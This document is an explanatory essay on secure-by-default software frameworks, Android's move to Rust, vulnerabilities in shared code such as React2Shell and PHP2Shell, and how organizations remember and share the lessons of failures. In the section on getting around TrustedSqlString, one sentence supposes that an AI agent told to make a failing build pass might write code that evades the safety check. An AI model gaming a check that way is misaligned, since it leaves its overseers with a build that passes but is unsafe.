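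The cause of a failure is harder to record than how often it occurs. When a login form fails, an engineer can point to the line that built the query by joining pieces of text. Two AI models may both deceive users, one because its training rewarded pleasing answers and the other for reasons its developers can't identify. Giving both the same label would help people count cases but might suggest the wrong fix.

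The catalogue could start by describing behaviour and add causes as researchers find them. This would partly follow the existing method, since MITRE points out that CWE already defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. But entries would need to say plainly when no reliable remedy exists, because a developer who has found a working fix for SQL injection in the catalogue might wrongly expect one for prompt injection.

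## How do secure-by-default frameworks remove a flaw, and why have they not spread everywhere?

MITRE's entry for SQL injection advises programmers to use parameterized queries. A framework, the ready-made code that programmers build an application on, can make it very hard to use anything else. Google has taken this approach for more than a decade, and its method for preventing SQL injection is simple.

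The aim is to keep risky operations out of ordinary code. Programs still have to query databases, so Kern puts each risky operation inside a safe abstraction, a module that ensures every safety precondition holds, so callers can't use it unsafely. `getWidgetsBy` isn't a safe abstraction, because it depends on every caller remembering not to pass it a visitor's text.

### How TrustedSqlString works

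A string contains only characters, with no record of where they came from. A database function that receives the condition `colour = 'red'` therefore can't check whether a programmer wrote it or a visitor typed it.

Google records the origin in the value's type. Types tell the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, what kind of value each variable holds. If a function expects a date and the programmer passes it a number, the compiler reports an error and doesn't produce a program. Google's type for database commands is TrustedSqlString, and it prevents SQL injection like this:

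1. The query function accepts only a TrustedSqlString. Code that passes it an ordinary string doesn't compile.
2. Programmers can create a TrustedSqlString only through a few approved functions. These accept text that appears in the program's own source code, or that comes from another trusted place such as a configuration file.
3. Programmers can join one TrustedSqlString to another, but no function adds an ordinary string to one.
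4. Whatever a visitor types therefore has to travel separately, as a parameter.

In the widget shop, the repaired code might look like this, where `trusted` is one of the approved functions:

```
function getWidgetsBy(criterion: TrustedSqlString, value):
    query = trusted("SELECT * FROM widgets WHERE ") + criterion
    return db.Query(query, value)

getWidgetsBy(trusted("colour = ?"), "red")                  # compiles
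getWidgetsBy(trusted("colour = ?"), searchBox)              # compiles
getWidgetsBy(trusted("colour = '" + searchBox + "'"), "")   # error
```

The last line repeats the old mistake. It fails because `trusted` accepts only text that is fixed before the program runs, and `searchBox` contains text that a visitor types later.

The type also deals with the problem of distant code. If a programmer leaves `criterion` as an ordinary string, `getWidgetsBy` won't compile, because it can't turn that string into a query. To fix the error, the programmer has to require a TrustedSqlString from every caller, and those callers have to require one from theirs. The error ends up on the line where the colleague adds the search box, while he is still writing it. He doesn't need to know what `getWidgetsBy` does with his text, or even that SQL injection exists.

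The way to check that text comes from the source code depends on the programming language. In Go, the approved function can take a parameter of a private type that other modules can't name. Go automatically converts text written directly in the program to that type, but not ordinary string variables. Java has no equivalent, so Google runs a separate check when it builds the program.

A TrustedSqlString can be made only from the programmer's own text or by joining other TrustedSqlStrings, so no query contains anything from a visitor. This rule is stricter than necessary, since it also rejects a query with a harmless number pasted into it. Kern accepts this because a compiler can check that a query is made only of the programmer's own text, but "safely constructed" is too vague for it to check.

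Some queries take a little more work under this rule. If visitors can sort widgets by price or by name, the column can't be a parameter, because it is part of the command. The programmer writes both versions of the command in the source code, and the program runs the one that matches the visitor's choice.

### Build checks and the list of exceptions

The type doesn't help if a programmer ignores it and calls the original database function, which still accepts any string. Google also checks new code for direct calls to risky functions, either during compilation or before the code is merged into the main codebase. A forbidden call stops the build like any other error, and the error message names the safe alternative. Kern considers this better guidance than a compulsory training course, because developers get it when they need it and can't forget it.

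A few modules do need the original function, including the one that sends the finished query to the database. Security experts control a central list of these exceptions. Before adding a module, they review all of it, because the safety of the database call may depend on a line far from it. A company with a small code base needs only a script that searches each change for the names of forbidden functions.

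All this deliberately slows down anyone who wants to write risky code. But developers would find it intolerable to ask for exceptions every week, so the experts also have to supply safe functions for almost everything developers want to do. Supplying these functions is probably the larger part of the work.

A determined programmer can still get around the type. Kern describes a function that takes a visitor's text one character at a time, looks each character up in a table of trusted one-letter strings, and joins the results. The function compiles and makes SQL injection possible again. He reports that this isn't a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously wrong that a well-meaning developer is very unlikely to write it. Google's experience is mostly with human developers, though. An AI agent told to make a failing build pass might be more willing to write such code,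 so reviewing new code may matter more than it used to.

### The same idea for cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is harder to prevent than SQL injection because a web page has many places where text can go, and each needs different treatment. Consider a template, which is a page with gaps for the program to fill in:

```
<p>No account for {name}</p>
<a href="{homepage}">Visit my home page</a>
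```

In the first gap, escaping `<` is enough. In the second, a visitor could supply an address beginning with `javascript:`, which can run as a script when someone clicks the link. Google's template system uses the surrounding markup to identify each kind of gap and applies the right treatment every time, so the developer only has to write `{name}`.

Sometimes a program needs to insert real markup, such as a visitor's comment with a word in bold. It does this with a type called SafeHtml, which plays the same role as TrustedSqlString. Only approved functions can create a SafeHtml value, and they escape or clean the text first. The template inserts SafeHtml unchanged and escapes ordinary strings, so a developer no longer has to find out whether a colleague has already escaped a customer's name. At worst, the page escapes the name twice and shows customers odd symbols, which an attacker can't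 exploit.

Scripts can also change the page after it has loaded, for instance by assigning text to a property called `innerHTML`. The browser then interprets that text as markup. These scripts are written in JavaScript, which has no compiler that could reliably enforce the types. Google's engineers therefore proposed a web standard, Trusted Types, that moves the check into the browser. When a site turns it on, the browser accepts only values of the special type for `innerHTML`, not ordinary strings. A programmer who assigns an ordinary string by mistake then breaks a feature of the page instead of letting an attacker in.

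### Results at Google

By 2024, cross-site scripting flaws at Google had fallen from tens a year in each large application to low single digits a year across all applications built on the new frameworks. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* called SQL injection "essentially a nonissue" in the company's own code. Kern's November 2025 report gives even lower figures. Hundreds of web applications on the hardened frameworks had together averaged less than one cross-site scripting report a year over several years. Hundreds of applications that used the safe database functions had no reported SQL injection flaws in more than ten years. Google Photos, which was built on these frameworks from the start, has never had a reported cross-site scripting flaw.

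The fall in reports probably reflects fewer flaws rather than less searching. Google has more applications than it had ten years ago, and outsiders have strong reason to search them, because a flaw in Gmail is worth far more to an attacker than one in an obscure plugin.

It is still one company's account of its own work, from engineers who designed the system. Google also changed other things in those years and kept no teams on the old frameworks for comparison. However, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that some of the remaining risk comes from old components that developers haven't yet converted and that Google exempts from the checks. This supports the paper's explanation, because if developers had simply become more careful, there would be less reason for the risk to collect in the unconverted code.

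Independent comparisons are scarce. An early one, by Matthew Finifter and David Wagner in 2011, examined nine versions of the same web application in three programming languages. Automatic framework protections seemed to prevent flaws, while protections that developers had to remember to use did little good. The language made no visible difference. Nine programs are a small sample, and today's frameworks are quite different, but the result agrees with Google's.

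### Android and memory errors

Memory errors are very different from injection flaws, so they are a good test of whether the approach works elsewhere. The safe abstraction here is the programming language itself. Rust checks that a position exists in a list before reading it, and its compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it. Developers can switch off some of these protections, but only inside a block marked `unsafe`.

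Around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's operating system for phones, began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ alone. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

Memory-safety flaws' share of all vulnerabilities can fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers are more informative. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. If these numbers count the same flaws as the percentages, vulnerabilities of other kinds rose from about 70 to perhaps 150 over the same period. That rise doesn't account for the improvement, because the number of memory-safety flaws itself fell by more than three-quarters while most of the operating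 system was still in C and C++.

Android's team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The 5,000-fold difference is imprecise, because it rests on a single flaw and people have had many more years to search the older code. But even if the team has found only one in a hundred of the flaws in its Rust, there would be 100 flaws, or 20 per million lines, which is still a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

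The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program that reads image files, and it was in a block of `unsafe` code. The team fixed it before any public release. An attacker couldn't have exploited it on a phone with Android's usual memory allocator anyway, because the allocator puts forbidden areas around large pieces of memory, and a program that strays into one crashes. (The crash report didn't make clear that an overflow had caused the crash, which slowed the engineers down.)

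About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, we would expect them to contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the actual number is so low, but suggests that `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on, that developers wrap the risky lines in safe abstractions, and that reviewers look at them more closely.

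The team also found that Rust saves time. It compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Teams may choose Rust for the jobs that suit it, in which case the comparison would overstate its advantage. But if the figures are roughly right, a company that gains little from better security might still switch to Rust to release features sooner.

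These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding. Android's updates for November 2026 alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is about as many as the percentages imply for all of 2024, though the monthly updates may cover more components. A breakdown of the 2026 flaws by programming language would be a much harder test of Rust than the 2025 figures.

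### Why the method hasn't spread further

The most obvious obstacle is old code. Changing the query function to require a TrustedSqlString breaks every existing call to it, and few companies have had much reason to pay for repairing them all. Google hasn't finished converting its old code either. Rebert and Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design*, counted hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use at the company and thought a large-scale rewrite would probably remain impractical. AI models have since made such conversions cheaper, but engineers still have to test the result.

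Android's experience suggests that a company can get much of the benefit without changing old code. Google (2024) cites a large study of vulnerability lifetimes that found the vast majority of vulnerabilities in new or recently changed code. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. At a steady rate of decline, the density would halve every 1.7 to 2.8 years. A company with a limited budget should therefore start with new code.

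There are two reasons for caution. Old code looks safer partly because people have already found the easy flaws, and AI tools are now finding ones that earlier searches missed. The argument also works best for a product that gets regular attention. `getWidgetsBy` may sit untouched for ten years and become dangerous when somebody adds a search box.

Google also has the unusual advantage that its developers share libraries and build tools, so one team can change the query function and enforce the new rule for everybody. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes a small group of security engineers who support many thousands of web developers. A firm with twenty developers can't employ such a group. A big company that grew by buying others, each with its own languages, databases and build systems, can't reach every product with a single change.

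Small firms can use frameworks maintained by others, and most do. These have helped a great deal, since many automatically escape text in web pages. But they often leave out the part that makes Google's system strict. Google created the Go language, yet the database function in Go's standard library still accepts any string as a query. A developer outside Google who learns Go from the official documentation therefore starts with the risky operation. Changing that function now would break a huge number of other people's programs, and nobody has the authority over the world's Go code that Google's security team has over Google's own.

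The programming languages used on the web are another obstacle. TrustedSqlString works only if other code can't tamper with its contents, and languages vary in how well they prevent this. Rust and Go protect private data fairly strictly. Java's reflection feature lets a program access another module's private values. In many dynamic languages, such as Python, privacy is mostly a naming convention. Companies that use these languages can still forbid risky functions with build checks, but they get weaker guarantees.

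Google has tried to help other companies adopt the approach. Hansen and Kern (2024), in *Tackling cybersecurity vulnerabilities through Secure by Design*, announced a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation and funding for work on Rust in the Linux kernel. They also noted that there was still no widely adopted guide for organizations that want to start. A guide would help a company that has decided to change, but the company would still have to find time for the work.

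### Escape hatches

Every practical framework has escape hatches, features that let developers bypass its protection. Its designers can't foresee every query or page that developers will need, and a framework that made some of them impossible would lose its users. React, a library for building web pages, escapes text automatically but has a property, `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, that inserts raw markup. Many database libraries that build queries safely also accept a query as a plain string.

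Giving the escape hatch an alarming name helps, because a reviewer can search for the name and a developer has to type it. But a developer with a deadline can still copy the line from a website. At Google, the same developer would have to ask the security team to be added to the list of exceptions, even though the escape hatch itself may be identical.

Companies can easily copy this part. Any firm that reviews its code can search each change for `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` or `pickle.loads` and require a second opinion when either appears. That search would have missed `recv_pyobj()`, the function behind the ShadowMQ flaws, unless someone had first noticed that it calls pickle and added it to the list. So the method needs at least one person who knows the libraries well.

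### Flaws that depend on the application's own rules

A framework can recognise unsafe SQL because the same rule applies to every application. Other weaknesses depend on each business's own rules. Suppose customers of the widget shop may see their own orders, support staff may see everyone's, and a supplier may see orders only for the widgets it makes. Deciding who may do what is called authorization. If the developer forgets to check permissions on one page, a customer can read a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address, even if the page's code is safe in every other way.

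Frameworks can help when developers forget a security check. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, compares two designs. In the first, each page does its own access check, so one omission is enough to expose data, and a reviewer has to reread every page for each new release. In the second, developers write the access rules in one place in a simple format, and the framework applies them to each request before the application's own code runs. A reviewer then needs to read only the rules and the framework. The framework can also reject any page that has no rule.

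However, the framework can't check whether the rule is right. If a developer writes a rule that lets suppliers see all orders, the framework will enforce it. Only somebody who knows the shop's agreements with its suppliers could spot the mistake. So frameworks can probably make missing authorization much rarer, but there is little reason to expect the near-zero figures that Google reports for SQL injection. This also matters for the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue, where missing authentication, a closely related mistake, ranks fourth.

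### When the shared code has the flaw

When a risky operation moves into shared code, a mistake there affects everyone who uses it. A severe example came from React in December 2025. Recent versions let a script in the browser call a function on the server. The browser sends the function's inputs as a stream of data, and React rebuilds them on the server. According to CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), React rebuilt them unsafely, so anyone could run code on the server by sending it a suitable request, without logging in. The flaw, soon known as React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

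This was unsafe deserialization, more than ten years after Frohoff and Lawrence had shown the industry its dangers. A company could be exposed even if its own developers had written no unsafe code, because the flaw came from a newer feature of React, the same library whose automatic escaping had protected them from a different weakness.

The repair was quick. According to RodHat's *React2Shell CVE-2025-55182* (2026), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November, Meta confirmed it the next day, a fix existed on 1 December, and the React team published its advisory on 3 December. By contrast, when researchers found unsafe deserialization in Java products in 2015, companies such as Oracle, IBM and Cisco each had to repair their own products.

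Once the fix was written, every organization that used React still had to install it. CERT-EU told them to update the affected packages and any framework that contained them. At CMU, the university that hosts CERT/CC, the security office sent instructions to staff across campus and wrote its own scanner to find vulnerable servers, because commercial scanners couldn't detect the flaw yet.

Some organizations were still exposed a year later. Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026) describes attackers who used the flaw against more than 400 organizations to steal passwords and access keys. The original report, *React2Keys* by the security company CloudSEK, counts more than 19,000 victims, presumably because its unit is smaller than an organization. The stolen keys gave access to AI services, cloud accounts and payment systems, among other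 things.

PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and a large part of the web, had its own emergency in October 2026. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Researchers at the security company Wiz wrote that 70% of the internet was affected, as Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reported. (That is roughly the share of websites that use PHP, and not all of them were necessarily open to attack.)

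The central fix came too late to prevent the first attempts to exploit the flaw. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and the PHP developers released new versions on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October and found that mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. In one successful attack, a group with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026).

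Even attentive administrators had trouble. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and whether it had installed properly. Some depended on other suppliers, because PHP can be inside a product whose buyer has never heard of it. Kovacs's *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Cisco, Fortinet, Red Hat and others published advisories while they checked their own products. All PHP users also depend on the central developers' timetable. A few days later, Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported a further flaw that could let attackers run code and would not get an emergency fix.

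### Is shared code worth the risk?

When companies share code written by a skilled team, fewer of them are likely to be exposed to a flaw, but any flaw in that code exposes them all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies need a module that rebuilds data from a browser. If each writes its own and one in ten gets it wrong, 100 companies have a flaw. If they all use one module from a skilled team, and the chance of a flaw in it is one in a hundred, the expected number of exposed companies is ten. That average combines a 99% chance that nobody is exposed with a 1% chance that all 1,000 are, on the same day and to the same attack.

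With separate code, an attacker has to find each flaw individually. This advantage has probably helped protect small companies with unusual programs, since few criminals would spend a week studying one. AI tools have made this search much easier, so the protection is likely to weaken. Flaws in separate programs also get less attention from friendly researchers, and there is nobody to write one fix for all of them.

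Shared code therefore seems the better choice for most companies, provided that they can install updates quickly. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* says that Google's engineers routinely add new protections to existing applications through the frameworks, often without any work by the teams that maintain those applications. React's developers can't do that for the companies that use React. Automatic updates would narrow this gap, but a company that installs every update immediately risks having one break its product.

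The risk of relying on shared code also depends on how much of it experts have to trust. In TrustedSqlString, that part is small and seldom changes, so they can check it thoroughly. Relying on React's method of rebuilding data sent from a browser was much riskier, because the feature was fairly new and read complicated input from strangers.

A central fix can also be incomplete. Django, a popular web framework for Python, has an optional component for maps and other geographic data. In August 2026 its maintainers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker write files on the server. In October they fixed a related flaw that the first repair had missed, and on 2 December they released a third fix because the same kind of data could still enter through a route the new protection didn't cover. The Hacker News' *New Django4Shell Vulnerability Enables Django RCE via GeoDjango Form Validation* (2026)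 explains that an attacker with a login could use that route to run code.

Django's convenient defaults made the third flaw worse. The framework automatically creates an administration form for each type of data a developer registers, and those forms accepted the dangerous input by default. The October release notes had reminded developers to validate all untrusted input before use. That left validation to developers, who in this case may not have written the form or known that it accepted map files.

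## How well do organizations remember lessons and learn from one another?

A reminder in Django's release notes protects an application only if somebody on the team has read it, remembers it and still works there. Developers change jobs often, so a company can lose a lesson it once learned, and its competitors may never hear of it.

### What a team loses when a developer leaves

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhou and colleagues estimated how much knowledge software projects could lose when developers leave, much as banks estimate how much money they could lose in an unusually bad period. They used the version histories of Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company, to find which developer had last changed each line. They counted a file as abandoned if people who had left accounted for at least 90% of its lines.

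Suppose Maria wrote 95 of the 100 lines in the file that contains `getWidgetsBy`. The file counts as abandoned from the day she leaves until her colleagues have rewritten six of her lines.

At Avaya, departures left an average of 209 files abandoned each quarter, but the median was only 130. In the worst 5% of quarters, the expected loss was 797 files, or 3.8 times the average, so a manager who plans for a typical quarter will badly underestimate the losses in a bad one. The 797 figure is a rough estimate because it had to be extrapolated. Nassif and Robillard report in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* that the Avaya data covered only eight quarters, which is too few to measure a one-in-twenty event directly.

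Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and seven other open-source projects. They found broadly the same pattern, and some of the extreme losses were worse than those in the original study. Abandoned files often stayed in the program for a long time. A finding from 2016 is more reassuring. The real losses differed from those in simulations where developers left at random, which suggests that the developers who had written the most code were less likely to leave.

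The method assumes that only the last person to edit a line understands it. In It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a reviewer doubted that file changes capture knowledge accurately, but had no better measure. Colleagues who review code learn about it too. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) reports that 79% of files are at risk on average if only authors count as knowing them, and substantially fewer if reviewers count as well. It also cites studies at Google and Microsoft in which reviewing doubled the number of files a developer knew. The 2016 figures therefore probably overstate the loss at companies that review their code.

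For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021), Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies to learn what kind of knowledge disappears when people leave, which counting files doesn't show. He collected 41 situations in which a departure had hurt a team, and sorted the departures by whether they were sudden or expected, permanent or temporary, and complete or partial. A retired engineer who leaves a phone number and some notes has only partly left, while someone who moves to another department may be completely unavailable to the old team. One participant asked a colleague about the colleague's earlier work and found that he had forgotten it entirely.

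People often most missed knowing the reason behind the code. They could read what a program did but couldn't tell whether its designer had intended it. One developer had to contact several teams and former product owners before making "a single piece of correction line". Written records were of limited help. Some were out of date, and one company deleted a departing employee's recordings along with everything else. Another participant needed the expert just to find the documentation.

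*Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports a similar problem at a national space research centre, where six of ten participants said their teams had lost knowledge of past failures through staff turnover. These groups are small, and Robillard recruited his participants through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how teams lose knowledge than of how often they lose it.

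### Does turnover lead to security flaws?

Some evidence suggests that software gets worse when people leave. Audris Mockus found in 2010 that customers were more likely to report defects in code that people had recently left. Newcomers made no such difference, which It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011) suggests may be because they start with simple tasks. But when other researchers repeated the analysis on Chrome and controlled for the number of people sharing the code, more departures were associated with fewer defects. These findings are also about defects in general, most of which aren't security flaws.

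In the most direct test, *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) counted the engineers who had worked on each program file in Windows Vista and left Microsoft before Vista's release. They compared this with the number of vulnerabilities Microsoft later fixed in the file. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They suggested that departing engineers take knowledge of a component's structure with them.

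That may be true, but the same study found similar correlations for engineers who were still at Microsoft (0.26) and for lines of code (0.28). Large files that many people edit have more vulnerabilities, and they also have more former editors. The difference between 0.27 and 0.26 is far too small to show that engineers leaving matters in itself. Vista also had only 66 recorded vulnerabilities in more than 40 million lines of code, which makes any pattern hard to see.

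A project can also reintroduce vulnerabilities when it isn't short of people. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports 76 cases in ImageMagick, a widely used free image-processing program, in which the fix for one vulnerability created another. In May 2018, for example, a developer enlarged a block of memory by one entry to stop the program from overrunning it. The block was still too small for some images, and the new flaw remained for 313 days and six releases until somebody set a minimum size.

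ImageMagick had between four and seven main contributors in every six-month period, so there was always someone to review the fixes. The backlog of unresolved reports, however, tended to grow around the four cases that the researchers examined closely, so overwork is at least as plausible an explanation as forgetting. But this is a single project with no comparison group, and we can't tell from the number of contributors whether they were the same people throughout.

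Turnover could well make known weaknesses more likely to return, but none of these studies shows that it does. Nobody seems to have tracked a particular lesson, such as a team's decision to stop unpickling network messages, to see whether the team still applied it after the person who made that decision left.

### Why a test can outlast its author

Levitt and March (1988) review research on organizational learning and describe how organizations turn lessons into routines that can remain in use after the people who learned them have left. A written routine still needs someone to follow it, but in software a machine can do so.

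Suppose the widget shop discovers the SQL injection flaw in its search box and Maria repairs it. If she only remembers the episode, the shop loses the knowledge when she leaves. If she writes a comment above `getWidgetsBy`, it helps only those who open the file. She can also write an automated test that searches for widgets of the colour `red' OR 'a'='a`. The repaired program finds none, since no widget has that colour, whereas the flawed version would return every widget in the shop. If somebody rewrites the search page three years later and repeats the mistake, the test fails within minutes, even if nobody there remembers the original flaw.

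The test covers only the search page, so it won't help when another programmer makes the same mistake on a new page for suppliers. A compiler rule such as Google's TrustedSqlString also applies to pages added later.

Even with a test in place, a team can forget why it was written. A programmer whose release is blocked by an odd search for `red' OR 'a'='a` may guess that the test is obsolete and delete it, much as Robillard's participants had to guess what their predecessors were trying to do. A one-sentence note describing the original attack would make this less likely. One commenter on Robillard's findings said that his team already asks for such notes during code review whenever the purpose of code isn't obvious.

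Some knowledge is hard to turn into a test. A manager told Robillard that after a handover session, people think they have understood everything until a customer has a real problem. An experienced engineer may recognise that a design will cause trouble before being able to say exactly what will go wrong, but a test needs a definite right answer.

### Learning from other firms' failures

Software companies rarely let outsiders study how lessons move between them, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza shops in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The shops all belonged to the same franchise but had ten owners between them. As a shop made more pizzas, it learned to make each one at a lower cost, but it lost this knowledge quickly. Shops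 learned from others with the same owner but not from those with different owners.

If knowledge about making pizza doesn't spread between shops with different owners, it would be surprising if knowledge about deserialization spread freely between Oracle and Cisco. But the pizza study measured everyday efficiency, and lessons from serious failures may spread further because those failures can attract investigators and news coverage.

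Railway accidents suggest that organizations do learn from one another. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was close to its target, it learned mainly from its own operations. When the rate was well above or below the target, it learned less from its own experience and more from its competitors'. By analogy, a software company that thinks its number of flaws is normal has little reason to study a competitor's breach.

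Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, returned to the same industry and period to study how lessons spread. Railways learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, but largely through government agencies, which investigated accidents and made recommendations, and regulators, which imposed new rules. The recommendations helped more than the agencies' analyses of the accidents. Publishing an account of what went wrong at one company may therefore achieve little unless somebody also tells the others what to change.

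*Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined the records of companies and government agencies that launch satellites and spacecraft. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. They also learned from other organizations' failures, as Winnipeg Agilist's *celebrate failure part 1* (2012) notes.

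Madsen and Desai also explain why organizations learn so little from near misses. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated only briefly. A few months later, the same kind of accident destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. A company that finds an SQL injection flaw before any attacker does is in the same position as NASA after the Atlantis flight.

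A serious objection to the statistics is that a common method can find learning where there is none. The method relates an organization's chance of failure to its running totals of past successes and failures, and *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the rocket study and the 2007 railway study among those that use it.

A company can seem to learn from failure even if the outcome of each rocket launch is as random as a coin toss. Suppose it launches four rockets and only the third fails. The third and fourth launches both come after two successes, but the fourth also comes after a failure. Because the fourth launch went better, the company seems to have learned from that failure. But the number of past failures could rise while the number of past successes stayed the same only because the third launch failed, so the earlier launch in this comparison had to be a failure.

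The paper tested how much this matters by applying the usual method to 1,000 simulated outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure. The method found strong evidence of learning, even though the outcomes were random, and many repeated simulations gave similar results. When the paper applied a better method to real liver transplants, it found little sign that surgeons learned from failure.

They didn't reanalyse the rocket or railway data, and the controls in those studies may have reduced the problem. Still, the 89% and 34% shouldn't be taken as precise measurements. The findings about other firms may be somewhat more reliable, because a competitor's crash doesn't enter the company's own totals in this mechanical way. However, running totals also cause other statistical problems.

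Rocket companies also have an advantage over software companies because everybody can see a rocket explode. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes spaceflight as a field where failures are "high profile and hard to conceal". Software companies can often repair a flaw in private. The companies that remain visible are also a misleading sample, because those that failed badly enough have disappeared. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that people who study only the survivors can form false beliefs about what works. If ten startups skip security reviews to release sooner and two become famous, other founders may conclude that skipping reviews is good business.

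### When people take lessons with them

When employees change jobs, they may bring their new employer some of the knowledge their old one loses. An engineer who moves from Google to a bank might ask in her first week why the bank's database function accepts ordinary strings. She can't take Google's libraries with her, but she knows that the problem has a solution and roughly how to build it.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced the careers of people with important semiconductor patents and concluded that engineers who changed jobs helped spread knowledge among nearby firms. But patents record inventions, and engineers may be less eager to tell a new employer about failures, especially their own.

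Both effects matter for the AI labs, which lost some prominent safety staff in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

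Robinson presumably knows things that the published reports leave out, such as why his team trusted one test more than another. If he was the only person who knew some of those reasons, OpenAI may have lost them. A developer told Robillard that he and his colleagues avoid contacting people who left a while ago unless they have no choice, and a public quarrel may make such contact harder. But many people work on safety reports, and most of the others who worked on these may still be at OpenAI.

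Another lab, a regulator or an independent research group could learn from either man if he joined it, though how much he could pass on would depend partly on his confidentiality agreements. Their public warnings have reached far more people than either man would reach at a new employer, but engineers elsewhere can't learn which test to run from a warning that a lab is irresponsible. It's too early to say whether the losses or the gains are larger. That depends on whether the old employer repeats mistakes that the person who left used to catch, and whether a new employer avoids them.

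### How aviation makes lessons travel

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its clearance to land, descended too early and narrowly missed the high ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no warning reached the other airlines. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

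United had responded to a near miss as a good company does, but the lesson stayed within the company, as it did with the pizza shops. *No Firm Is an Island* points out that bodies above firms also learn from serious failures and press the whole industry to act on the lessons. American aviation has three arrangements for doing this.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, soon after the crash. It lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional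 violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it from somebody else.

People often don't report failures because they fear blame. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but said their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Even when people are protected from punishment, reports are incomplete because most are voluntary. They are useful for discovering hazards but, like CVE records, poor for measuring how common a mistake is.

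The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can demand evidence. It has been fully separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airline. Nobody can use its official conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute their wording.

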